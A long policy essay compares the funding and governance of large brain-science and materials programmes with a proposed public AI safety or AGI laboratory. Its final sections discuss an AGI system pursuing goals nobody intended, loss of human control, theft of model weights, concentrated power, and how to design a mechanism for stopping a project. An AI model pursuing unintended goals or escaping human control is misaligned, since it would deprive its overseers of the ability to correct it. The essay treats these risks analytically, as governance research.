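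The Commission reopened the call in June after negotiating with the HBP. It then awarded €38 million for EBRAINS 2.0, which began in January 2024, three months after the HBP's grant ended, and runs until 2026. EBRAINS lists 59 partner institutions in 16 countries. An equal split would give each about €215,000 a year, enough to employ two or three people.

It is less clear who will pay in 2027. The EU's current research programme has one more year to run, and the next would cover 2028 to 2034, according to an opinion from the European Court of Auditors (2026), so EBRAINS can't count on the new programme for funding in 2027. Its place on Europe's list of priority research facilities brings prestige but no money. The new European Partnership for Brain Health, which CORDIS describes as a joint effort of the Commission and national governments, is for research on brain disorders. It may pay for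 projects that use EBRAINS, but that is different from paying for the servers and curators.

Lorents and colleagues describe a long-term plan to move EBRAINS from central EU funding to funding by national governments. EBRAINS has a central office in Brussels and 11 national nodes, which are groups of institutions that each provide some of its services. National funding spreads the cost, but if one government stopped paying, everyone could lose a service that its node provides. EBRAINS would also depend again on the national funders that had supplied so little of the HBP's money.

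A public AI safety project could leave behind something similar, such as a collection of models with planted flaws and a long series of test results. These would cost much less to maintain than to make, but their funding would need to be arranged before the main grant ended, because the people who know how to run the tests won't stay while a second application is considered.

### How small public AI budgets are

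The HBP was a big spender in its own field, since no company was putting more money into simulating a brain. A public AI laboratory would be a small spender from the start compared with the largest technology companies. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, Fortune reported in October 2026. The total is up to $740 billion, or about $2 billion a day. At that rate, the four companies would spend the equivalent of the HBP's ten-year budget in about eight hours and EFAI's starting money in well under a day. Even CFG's much larger laboratory would spend less than 2 per cent as much per year as the four companies.

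The comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because capital spending includes Amazon's warehouses and most of the data centres will serve paying customers. A public laboratory doesn't have to serve a billion users, so it is fairer to compare its budget with the cost of developing one frontier model. EFAI still does badly on that measure, because the cost is rising towards a billion dollars and beyond.

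The HBP's budget of €1 billion would be far too small for a race to AGI, but it would fund a very large safety programme. It is more than fifty times the British AI Security Institute's alignment fund. A safety team can also learn a good deal from models that companies have already paid to train, provided that the companies give it access.

### Why chips age faster than brain maps

The HBP's best-known product is its atlas of the human brain, which includes work older than the project's main grants. That work is BigBrain, a three-dimensional reconstruction of one person's brain in almost cellular detail, which researchers published in 2013. Eleven years later, Pipa and colleagues still called its resolution unique. Neuroscientists also still use the numbered areas of the cortex that Korbinian Brodmann drew in 1909. Human anatomy hasn't changed since then, so a good map stays useful until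 someone makes a better one, which can include the old data.

Computers from 2013 have fared much worse. The fastest supercomputer that year did about 34 quadrillion calculations per second, and by late 2024 the record was about 50 times higher. An old chip still calculates as well as it ever did, but a newer one would do more with the same space and electricity, and the old chip's owner has to compete with people who have the newer one. Large cloud companies write off their servers over five or six years.

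This affects EFAI directly, because the governments' contribution is measured in chip hours. Suppose a new generation of chips arrives every two years and does twice as much work per hour. If the governments supply 100 million hours a year on the same chips throughout, they will keep their promise, but an hour in the fifth year will do a quarter of the work of an hour on the newest chips. They could avoid this by promising an amount of computation, or by setting a maximum age for the chips.

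A safety project could use old chips for years, for example to run tests on smaller models. But a laboratory that trains frontier models would have to replace most of its hardware during a programme as long as the HBP.

Late funding also does more harm to an AI project than it did to the HBP, because AI changes while a project waits for its grants and the brain does not. According to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024), the EU spent €600 million less on AI than it had planned because its 2021 research programme started late. A budget timetable caused the delay, as it had with the HBP's two-year grants. The next programme is due to start in 2028, during EFAI's first five years, so a late start could delay any EU money EFAI expects from it.

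### What countries want for their money

Governments that pay for an international project usually want some of the money spent in their own countries. The European Space Agency's rules require it to award contracts to each country's companies roughly in proportion to what the country pays. Members of the ITER fusion reactor project mostly contribute finished parts instead of cash. Europe and South Korea each built sections of the same steel vessel. In 2022 ITER's managers reported that the edges of some sections didn't match well enough to weld, and the repairs added to the project's delays.

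The HBP had no formal quotas, but institutions in several countries hosted its six platforms. Katrin Amunts told Scientific American that the platforms were at first "rather independent". The HBP spent years connecting them. Even in 2023, Viktor Jirsa said that the robotics group had "zero link" to the more clinical group.

Dividing the work this way would be especially awkward for an AI laboratory. Thousands of chips constantly exchange results during training, so they work best in one place with very fast connections. If each of the seven countries insisted on hosting an equal share of EFAI's roughly 11,400 chips, every site would have about 1,600. Engineers can train a model across several sites, but it takes extra work and faster links, and a public laboratory would be accepting these disadvantages for political reasons. It would be better to put the chips in one country and guarantee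 the others computing time. Europe's shared supercomputers already work much like this, with countries receiving time according to what they paid.

Jobs are harder to share out. A member that pays a fifth of the budget may expect a fifth of the senior posts, even if it has fewer of the best candidates. Companies will also want a return. AMD, one of EFAI's founding partners, sells AI chips, so the laboratory's engineers may find it hard to choose a competitor's chips even when those suit the work better.

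### What CERN's treaty provides

CERN's member countries must contribute under a convention its founders signed in 1953. Each pays according to its national income and has one vote on the council. Together they provide well over a billion Swiss francs a year. A member can leave, as Spain did in 1969 before returning in 1983, but it must give notice and keep paying until the notice period ends.

| | CERN | Human Brain Project |
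|---|---|---|
| Basis | Treaty between governments | Framework agreement with separate grants |
| Duration | No end date | Ten years, in four phases |
| Who owes money | Every member, by national income | The Commission, one grant at a time |
| Other contributions | Detectors, mostly paid for by outside institutes | Partnering Projects, hoped for but never guaranteed |

The treaty doesn't protect CERN from cuts. In 1996, under pressure from Germany, the members reduced their contributions just as CERN was starting on the Large Hadron Collider, its biggest machine. Five years later, CERN's managers found that the machine would cost hundreds of millions of francs more than planned. CERN then borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank, which could rely on the members' future payments to cover the loan. The HBP couldn't have borrowed this way, because its future funding depended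 on grant proposals it hadn't yet written. Annual budgets offer even less protection, as the US BRAIN Initiative found when Congress cut its funding.

CERN also has something like Partnering Projects. It pays for the accelerator but only about a fifth or less of the cost of the large detectors, and universities and national agencies pay most of the rest. They do so because nobody else has such a machine, and they have to help build a detector if they want to study its collisions. The HBP offered useful software, data and computing time, but most neuroscientists could carry on without them.

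A public AGI laboratory would probably be in the HBP's position, since researchers can rent chips or a strong model from a company. A safety project might be closer to CERN's position if it could give outside scientists access to the inner workings of models that companies keep secret. National funders would then have a good reason to pay for their own teams to take part, but only if the companies could not withdraw the access at will.

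Steady contributions also suit a safety project better than a frontier laboratory. CERN's income stays roughly level from year to year, which works well for a machine that runs for decades. A frontier laboratory with level income would fall further behind each year as leading models became more expensive. A safety project could spend treaty money on staff and long-running tests, and rent chips on short contracts to avoid accumulating outdated ones.

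## Brain projects that had less trouble, and why

The HBP had a loosely defined goal, three directors who divided up the money, and partners who never paid their half. We can't tell from its history alone which of these did the most damage. Other large research programmes of the same years didn't have all three problems, and most had an easier time, though one lost more than half its budget in two years.

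### How the BRAIN Initiative chose its goals

The US BRAIN Initiative began with an idea almost as extravagant as Markram's. In 2012, six scientists proposed in the journal Neuron to record every pulse of every neuron in entire brain circuits, starting with small animals. The White House took an interest, and in April 2013 President Obama announced the initiative before anyone had settled what it would pay for.

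The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, gave that job to a working group led by the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and William Newsome. The group held workshops over the summer, published interim priorities in September and finished its plan, *BRAIN 2025*, in June 2014. Its seven priorities included a census of the brain's cell types, better maps of its circuits, and ways to switch chosen neurons on and off. They did not include recording every neuron in a human brain. The first five years were mostly for building tools and the next five mostly for using them, at a cost of $4.5 billion over the ten years.

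NIH then invited laboratories to compete for grants under each priority. A second group revised the plan in 2019, and NIH still uses both versions to define what it will fund, according to a notice copied in Grantable's *BRAIN Initiative*.

Members of the working group could apply for the money later, so they had a stake in how it was spent. But they couldn't award it to themselves, because separate panels scored the applications and NIH made the final choice. A neuroscientist who was turned down could apply again under another priority, with a different theory of the brain. In the HBP, someone who disagreed with the directors had to change the whole project or leave it. This difference is probably the main reason American neuroscientists never revolted, although some of them also worried that the initiative would take money from ordinary grants.

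### What the grants bought

By 2025 the initiative had supported nearly 1,800 researchers, according to the Dana Foundation (2025), a private funder of neuroscience. Its best-known product is probably its census of brain cell types. In 2023 teams with BRAIN grants published an atlas of the whole mouse brain with about 5,300 cell types, and a first draft of a human brain atlas with more than 3,000.

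Some of the tools have reached patients. *From Discovery to Hope* (Montojo 2026) describes a pilot study of people with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Researchers found fear-related patterns of activity in the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, and programmed implants to respond to them with electrical stimulation. After a year, the patients' symptoms had improved noticeably. Montojo heads the Dana Foundation and has supported the initiative for more than a decade, but she cautions that the study was small and that larger ones have to confirm it.

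It is harder to say how much of this would have happened without the initiative. *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience, 2014-2023* compared citations of work the initiative funded with those of the typical paper in the field. A reviewer objected that the study had no comparison group of other grants. Review panels pick strong proposals, so the resulting papers would probably have been cited more than average whoever funded them.

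### How Congress cut the budget

The initiative's money comes from a base allocation in the yearly budgets of ten NIH institutes and a supplement added by the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The supplement followed a fixed but uneven schedule until 2026. The figures for 2022 to 2025 come from NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, and those for 2026 come from the Society for Neuroscience's summary, *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026).

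| Budget year | Base | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $468 million | $152 million | $620 million |
| 2023 | $230 million | $450 million | $680 million |
| 2024 | $230 million | $172 million | $402 million |
| 2025 | $230 million | $91 million | $321 million |
| 2026 | $234 million | $195 million | $429 million |

The trouble started in 2023, the initiative's best-funded year, when the supplement jumped to $450 million and Congress halved the base. The total still rose, so the cut did little harm at the time. A year later the supplement fell as scheduled, and Congress did not restore the base. If the base had stayed at its 2022 level, the 2025 budget would have been $559 million instead of $321 million.

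The 2025 funding law kept most of NIH at the previous year's level, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The main exception was the account that held the Cures Act money.

NIH cancelled some of the BRAIN Initiative's calls for proposals in 2024, after many scientists had already applied (NIH BRAIN Initiative, *Notices of change for select BRAIN Initiative funding opportunities*, 2024). People inside NIH said that many of the applications received over the previous year were unlikely to be funded, according to The Transmitter's *What neuroscientists should know* (2024).

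The 2026 budget was a third higher, but a change in how NIH pays for grants meant that the same money funded fewer new grants. NIH usually pays for a grant one year at a time, but it has begun to pay for some in full at the start. This contributed to a 37 per cent fall in the number of new neuroscience grants in 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill* (2026).

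Suppose a funder has $100 million a year and supports 100 five-year grants of $1 million a year. Every year 20 grants end and 20 new ones start. If the funder switches to paying for new grants in full at the start, it still owes $80 million that year to the 80 grants under way. The remaining $20 million pays for only four new grants. The number climbs back to 20 over the next four years, but a young scientist who needed a grant in the first year may have left by then. Scientists who do win a grant are more secure than the HBP's researchers were, because no later budget can take the money away.

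The supplement ends with the 2026 budget. In spring 2026, 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million for the following year, the same amount as the base that Congress cut in 2023, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* (2026). The House of Representatives' 2027 bill has no Cures Act money, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. If Congress only repeats the 2026 base, the initiative will lose 45 per cent of its budget in a year. In late November the 2027 levels were still unsettled, and the stopgap law that keeps the government running expires on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (2026).

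Applicants now also have little time to apply. On 31 August 2026 NIH announced the Integrated BRAIN Circuits Program, which offers around $1 million a year to teams of three to six investigators who must coordinate closely and share their work. The deadline was 38 days later. "A month is crazy," a former grant recipient said in The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026). Such a short deadline favours people who already work together, even though the programme is meant to bring laboratories together.

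Yearly budget politics has affected the BRAIN Initiative since before its first grants. *The Government Shutdown Has Halted Obama’s $100M BRAIN Initiative* (Popular Science, 2013) reported that the October 2013 shutdown threatened to delay its start. The HBP's funding was more secure, because the EU's share held steady from 2016 until the project ended. Spreading the money over many laboratories gave American scientists little reason to fight one another, but their funding still depended on Congress.

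### A cubic millimetre of mouse brain

MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) had a much narrower goal. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started the programme in 2016 with about $100 million for five years. It wanted a map of one cubic millimetre of rodent cortex, about a five-hundredth of a mouse's brain, that showed both the wiring and what the neurons did. It also wanted better machine learning, and hoped theorists would use the map to find some of the rules by which a brain learns.

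IARPA hired three teams to work on different approaches. Harvard University led one and Carnegie Mellon University another. The third, which made the well-known map, combined three institutions:

1. **Baylor College of Medicine** showed videos to a mouse and recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in its visual cortex.
2. **The Allen Institute** cut the same piece of brain into more than 25,000 slices and photographed them with electron microscopes.
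3. **Princeton University** used AI to align the images and trace each cell from slice to slice.

The team began with a smaller block of tissue, so IARPA could see whether the method worked before paying for the full volume. It put the data online in 2021, and the main papers appeared in Nature journals in April 2025. The map contains more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses. It isn't fully finished, because the software made tracing mistakes and people had fully corrected only a small share of the neurons. But it has already helped answer an old question by showing that neurons that respond to similar things in a video are more likely to connect to each other, even over some distance.

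The project didn't produce the machine learning advances IARPA wanted, although IARPA had named specific skills, such as learning to recognise an object from a single example, and scientists knew how to test for them. By 2025 AI systems could do this fairly well, but their developers had used the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 without relying on any map of the cortex. Most of the help went from machine learning to brain mapping, since nobody could have traced the cells by hand in a reasonable time.

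Whether MICrONS succeeded therefore depends on which of its goals one counts. The map is a fine result for neuroscience, but an intelligence agency funded it to improve AI.

### How hundreds of people corrected the fly's wiring

Some of the software from MICrONS was reused to map the fruit fly brain. A group at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia had cut one fly's brain into about 7,000 slices, photographed them and made the images public in 2018. Princeton's AI traced the neurons, but it sometimes joined two cells or broke one into pieces, so people had to check the results.

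Mala Murthy and Sebastian Seung at Princeton put the tracings on a website called FlyWire and opened it to other laboratories. Newcomers practised on a separate copy before they could change the real one. Everyone could see each correction immediately, and the site recorded who had made it. A laboratory that studied smell could start by correcting the neurons for smell, then use the corrected circuit in its own research. Volunteers from Eyewire, an online game about tracing neurons, also helped identify cells in the fly's visual system.

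The finished map, with its 139,255 neurons, came out in October 2024. The organisers estimated that the corrections took about 33 person-years. More than a hundred laboratories took part, roughly as many institutions as the HBP had, and some were rivals. They cooperated because the work they did for the common map was mostly work they needed anyway. The HBP, by contrast, asked laboratories to hand their data to a platform that might be useful to them later.

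Tracing neurons also suits a crowd unusually well, because two people who disagree about where a neuron goes can check the same image, and usually one of them is right. The HBP's members disagreed about which facts about the brain mattered, which an image would not have settled.

### Japan and China

Neither Asian programme had a public revolt, but outsiders know much less about them. China's scientists planned their brain project to run from 2016 to 2030, but the first large call for proposals, worth about 3 billion yuan, came only in 2021. A third of the planned time had therefore passed before the main work began. The project is still running, and it is too early to judge its results.

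Japan's Brain/MINDS started on time and ran for its planned ten years, until March 2024. Brain/MINDS 2.0, which has a wider remit, succeeded it. The original programme produced genetically modified marmosets, an atlas of gene activity in the marmoset brain, and maps of the frontal lobe's connections. These are useful to the fairly small number of laboratories that keep marmosets. Few independent assessments of either programme exist in English, so the absence of a known scandal is weak evidence that they worked well.

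### The other Flagship

The Graphene Flagship is the closest comparison to the HBP because it had the same funder, start date and planned budget. It also fell short of the planned €1 billion. *European Commission has published reports on the ten-year achievements*, a notice about the official assessments, gives the two Flagships a combined budget of €1.2 billion. The HBP's share was €607 million, which leaves about €600 million for graphene. The shortfall therefore can't explain why one Flagship did better than the other.

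According to the notice, the Graphene Flagship produced 20 spin-off companies and more than 100 products on the market, and laid the groundwork for other uses, such as de-icing systems for aircraft. More than 200 scientific and industrial partners took part. Companies are useful partners because they demand results. A battery maker, for example, can measure in weeks whether graphene improves a battery, and will lose interest if it doesn't.

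The economic figures are more impressive but less reliable. Frégnac cites a projection that the Flagship would add €3.8 billion to the EU's economy and create 38,400 jobs between 2014 and 2030, and a figure of 13 times as many patent applications per euro as other EU projects. The Flagship commissioned the study from the research institute WifOR. The period runs seven years past the end of the programme, so part of the benefit was still a forecast, and the patent comparison includes many EU projects that never set out to patent anything. Nobody has published a comparable study of the HBP.

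Seventeen of the spin-offs had together raised over €130 million from private investors, which is better evidence because those investors risked their own money. That averages under €8 million per company, a respectable start but well short of the new industry that the phrase "wonder material" suggested.

The graphene project's scientists also had an easier promise to keep. They already had the material, and they could fail with solar panels and still succeed with brain implants. The HBP had many parts too, but the public knew it only for its plan to simulate a brain.

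### What a handful of cases can show

| Project | Could outsiders check the result? | Did teams compete inside it? | Was there a working method at the start? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBP's brain model | No | No | No | Not delivered |
| BRAIN Initiative | Yes, tool by tool | Yes | For many of the tools | Tools and atlases |
| MICrONS: the map | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a smaller scale | Delivered |
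| MICrONS: machine learning | Yes | Yes | No | Not delivered |
| Fruit fly map | Yes | No | Yes | Delivered |
| Graphene Flagship | Yes, product by product | No | For some uses | Much of it delivered |

The most common explanation for the successes is that they had measurable targets. Frégnac likewise observes that the HBP's foreign rivals were more technically targeted from the start. However, the machine-learning half of MICrONS had clear tests and still produced nothing that AI developers adopted. With a good target, a funder can see that a project is failing, but the researchers may still lack the idea they need to fix it.

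Competition between teams within a project explains less of the success. The fly map and the Graphene Flagship did well without it, and the machine learning in MICrONS fell short despite it. Competition may matter more for preventing disputes, since a funder with several teams doesn't have to choose one theory of the brain and offend the researchers who favor others.

Projects seem to have been able to attract a lot of publicity and still avoid much of the trouble. A president launched the BRAIN Initiative, and newspapers were excited about graphene long before it had many uses. But neither programme had promised to produce one spectacular object by a certain year, so critics had less to hold against them.

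The remaining explanation is that the successful projects had easier problems. They mostly enlarged something that already worked in a laboratory, as the Human Genome Project had. This explanation fits the table best but helps planners least, because people often call a problem easy only after somebody has solved it. In 2010 many neuroscientists would have called a map of 523 million synapses impossible. A planner can at least ask whether anyone has made a small version work. Blue Brain could run a small simulation but had no agreed way to tell whether the simulation was right.

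Their smaller size may also have helped, because there was less money to fight over. MICrONS cost about a sixth as much as the HBP, and the fly project was even smaller.

So few cases can't establish why some projects had less trouble. Suppose someone compares one failed project with four successful ones on 20 features that in truth make no difference. If each feature is as likely to be present as absent in any project, a given feature has a 1 in 32 chance of appearing in all four successes and not in the failure. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − (31/32)^20, or about 47 per cent. That feature would seem to explain the outcomes, and the observer would have no way of knowing that it was a coincidence. Real features also tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. For example, a working method makes it easier to set a measurable target, which in turn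 makes it easier to run a competition.

The most informative comparison is between the two halves of MICrONS, which had the same sponsor, budget and years. The next is between the two Flagships. Both comparisons suggest that the kind of problem matters more than the kind of organisation, but there are only two of them, and both depend on what counts as a success.

### Safeguarded AI in Britain

An AI safety programme called Safeguarded AI is now testing some of these designs. It has been given £59 million by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government modelled on the American ARPA. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, known as davidad. An earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* described the original aim as developing "the safety standards we need for transformational AI".

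The method, formal verification, means proving mathematically that a system does what a written specification requires. People describe the system and its surroundings mathematically and state what must never happen. An AI then proposes, say, a way to balance an electricity grid, along with a proof that the proposal obeys those rules. A small, trusted program checks the proof, so nobody needs to trust the AI.

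A proof covers every case that the description allows, while a million clean tests can only show that failures are probably rare. This gives Safeguarded AI something close to MICrONS's clear target, because a proof either passes the check or doesn't. But if the description leaves out a way for the grid to fail, the grid can still fail that way even though the proof is correct. A rule such as "don't mislead the user" is also much harder to write down than a limit on voltage, so the method covers only part of AI safety.

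The programme began with three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning to go with them, and applications. In June 2025 ARIA was looking for a single team to lead the machine learning, with a budget of £18 million, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), but it never chose one. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected, and companies would probably soon build what the team was supposed to build. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues that he would more likely than not pick nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed in a single call.

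One of ARIA's rules made it easier to drop the machine learning work. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan, repeats that an ARIA programme should pursue something that is unlikely to happen without it. Once the companies were going to do the machine learning anyway, ARIA had no reason to pay for it. The HBP had no such rule, and it could not have dropped a large part of its work so quickly, because partners in several countries depended on the money.

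Teams that had spent weeks on their applications lost that work because of the decision, and ARIA later dropped a second planned call, for uses in physical systems such as energy and supply chains. A few people made the machine-learning decision in private, which resembles how the HBP's three directors made decisions. Unlike them, Dalrymple was not voting money to his own laboratory, and he used his power to spend less.

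Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, has since become its director, and Dalrymple now advises it. The plan she published in May 2026 has two parts. One extends the mathematical tools so that large numbers of AI agents can use them. The other applies the tools to cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. These projects include work on containing AI agents and on protecting the code in millions of Android devices. A further call for applications is open. ARIA reviews them every quarter and may fund none.

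ARIA changed its goal more honestly than the HBP did. It said what it had learned, announced what it was stopping and kept the original plan available. But the new goal is narrower, and largely leaves out the hardest part of what the programme's first slogan promised. Proving that a firewall is secure is valuable because it protects people from AI-assisted hackers, but it doesn't show that a powerful AI system is itself trustworthy.

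### Designs that a safety programme could borrow

The BRAIN Initiative's way of setting goals would transfer easily to AGI projects. A group with no power to award grants could publish a list of safety problems, and laboratories with different theories could compete for the funding. The list would need more frequent revision than the American neuroscientists' list, which they updated after five years, because Safeguarded AI's assumptions lasted less than two.

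MICrONS suggests picking one small object and explaining it thoroughly. A funder could choose a small language model that anyone can download and ask teams to predict how it will behave after specific changes to its internal numbers. Judges could then make the changes and count the correct predictions. The risk, which MICrONS also faced, is that the teams explain the small model very well but learn little that applies to a frontier model. The funder should therefore require them to repeat the exercise on a larger model before paying for the next stage.

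FlyWire's methods could help label the patterns of activity inside AI models. Software can already pick out thousands of these patterns and guess what each stands for, but many of the guesses are wrong or vague. Laboratories could correct a shared list of labels, test each label on new text and get credit for their corrections. AI agents would probably do much of the checking, but people would still have to review a sample of their work because agents built on similar models might make the same mistakes.

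Graphene's link to industry is harder to copy. AI companies would be the natural customers for safety methods, and a method that none of them uses won't protect anybody. But while a battery maker wants a better battery, an AI company may not want a safety test that delays its next release. Companies' demand for a method would therefore be a good sign that it is practical, but not a reliable sign that it is strict enough.

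A public safety programme would also need more protection from yearly politics than the BRAIN Initiative has. The law that created ARIA bars ministers from dissolving it for ten years, although they can still reduce its budget. A legislature adding temporary money for safety research could avoid the American mistake by stating in the same law that the permanent budget may not fall while the extra money lasts. A later legislature could repeal the rule, but would have to do so openly.

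## Dangers of an AGI project that the brain projects never faced

An AGI project could do its worst harm after meeting every target. Its system might pursue goals nobody intended, thieves might copy it, or the people in charge of it might gain power that nobody could take back. The Human Brain Project, by contrast, could at worst have spent €607 million, built nothing useful and left neuroscientists divided. If it had succeeded completely, scientists would have had a model of a brain running on a supercomputer, and they could have switched it off.

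The dangers of AGI limit what people can learn from the brain projects. Realistic promises, clear tests and steady funding make a project more likely to reach its goal, but that helps only if reaching the goal is safe.

### Harm from success

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of three dangers if the United States races China to build AGI: China might win, the race might lead to war, or people might lose control of the AI. Fear alone could start a war, because a government might strike first if it worried that a rival's superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would soon find its nuclear submarines or shoot down its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence, but a government might attack before it knew whether he was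 right.

Exaggeration would be more dangerous in an AGI project than it was in neuroscience. The Human Brain Project misled its funders and annoyed other neuroscientists when it overstated its prospects. An AGI project that overstated its prospects to win its next grant might persuade a rival government to speed up its own AGI work.

The project's owners could be a danger even if the AI did exactly what they wanted. *AGI and World Government*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers whether the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government. This would require AI to improve itself very quickly and other countries to respond too late. If progress were slower, competitors would catch up and the project would have only ordinary power. But its founders have to write the rules before they know which will happen. *Thoughts on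 AGI and world government* points out that a governing board with final authority over everything will by default also control how the project's AI systems behave. The HBP's three directors had too much control over grants, and a similar arrangement in an AGI project could give a few people control over far more than research.

### Who can stop the project

An AGI project needs someone who can halt a training run or withdraw a model the same day a danger is suspected, probably without proof. No brain project needed that power. The European Commission could refuse the Human Brain Project's next grant, and nobody would have been hurt if it had taken a year to decide.

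The physicists building the atomic bomb faced a similar decision with much better theory. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the reaction would lose heat faster than it produced it, so it could not spread. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for a very capable AI. In November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

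Any decision to stop will therefore depend on judgement, and the number of people who have to agree matters a lot. Suppose seven governments, the number that have joined EFAI, each appoint an expert. The experts judge independently, and each has a 60 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a safe model for a dangerous one.

| Experts needed to stop the project | Chance of stopping a dangerous model | Chance of stopping a safe one |
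|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.8% | 52% |
| Any two | 98% | 15% |
| Any four (a majority) | 71% | 0.3% |
| All seven | 3% | Almost none |

The HBP's mediators wanted more people to share power, which was good advice for dividing up grants. In an emergency, however, a large board is dangerous if most of its members have to agree before the project can be stopped. If any two members can stop it, a large board is an advantage because more people are watching for problems. Restarting the project could still require a majority.

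Under this arrangement, a country might stop the project to extract a concession, so a stop should lapse after a few weeks unless a majority renews it. The table also applies only if the experts' errors are independent. Experts who all read the same report from the laboratory will tend to make the same mistake, so each would need direct access to the model.

The power to stop an AGI project should also rest partly outside the ministry that wants results. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress voted in 1974 to separate the two jobs. A government that had promised its voters a European or American AGI would have the same conflict of interest.

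### Secrecy and outside correction

Outside scientists could correct the Human Brain Project because they knew what it planned. An AGI project could also publish much of its plan, but it would have to keep the model's weights secret. The weights are the numbers that store what the model has learned. Anyone who stole them could run the model, and the project could do nothing afterward to recover the stolen copy.

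Spreading work across many institutions was one of the HBP's strengths, but it would make a dangerous model easier to steal. If all 155 HBP institutions had held a copy, each with an independent 1 per cent chance per year of losing it to thieves, the chance of at least one theft in a year would have been 79 per cent. With seven institutions, it would have been 7 per cent. The real risk per institution is probably higher than 1 per cent in some places. Belfield (2024) noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company then had security that would probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal staff, let alone a hostile state.

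However, secrecy has a poor record. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. Before the atomic bomb existed, the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their fission research secret, with limited success at best. Soviet spies later infiltrated the Manhattan Project. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that even with the security of Los Alamos, an AI project's key ideas would leak and its rivals would stay close behind. Leaving safety research until the end would be dangerous, because the project would have very little time to do it. Zaidi and Dafoe, also in Hatz's review, add that secrecy can worsen an organisation's decisions by limiting who can discuss them.

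An AGI project could publish its goals, spending, safety tests and accidents while keeping its model's weights and training methods secret. Some results could be published only in part. A finding that a model can help design a virus is important to the public, but the details would help a terrorist. A few outsiders with security clearance could read the full report and publish their conclusions. They would be a weaker check than the hundreds of neuroscientists who signed the 2014 letter, because the government could deny clearance to its harshest critics.

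Rivals also find it hard to share safety methods. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's study of how the United States cooperated on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. For complex technologies, a written description wasn't enough. Engineers had to work together closely, which took a good deal of trust because it risked revealing secrets. An AI safety project with both American and Chinese members would probably have the same difficulty sharing any method that required access to a model's internal numbers.

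### What a delay costs when rivals keep going

Nobody was racing the HBP to simulate a human brain, so when a grant came late, the project lost time and money for salaries, but it didn't fall behind a competitor. A public AGI laboratory would have competitors from its first day, and most of them would be ahead. If it stopped for safety reasons, competing companies could carry on.

Anthropic, one of the leading companies, has now tried stopping on its own. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that it had put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No accident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than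 100 technical staff to safety work and has limited its own use of one frontier model until it has tested that model further.

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead over the nearest rival, and between 12 and 23 per cent of a 6 to 12 month lead over China.

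*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) instead measures the delay by how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate a median of only two to three days, which they think is slightly too low. The figure is small partly because Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments, which Amodei says will make up some, "but far from all", of the lost time.

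A waiting period might achieve more than a one-off pause of a single training run, because it holds up research again with every new model. Anthropic won't use a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable until 14 days after training it. Lifland expects this rule, if Anthropic keeps to it, to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates come from a model with very wide uncertainty, but the comparison between a one-off pause and a repeated wait depends less on the exact figures.

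Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would use the time for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Evaluators inside the company could check this against its plans for its chips. A public project should record such plans in advance so that people can tell whether a pause is real.

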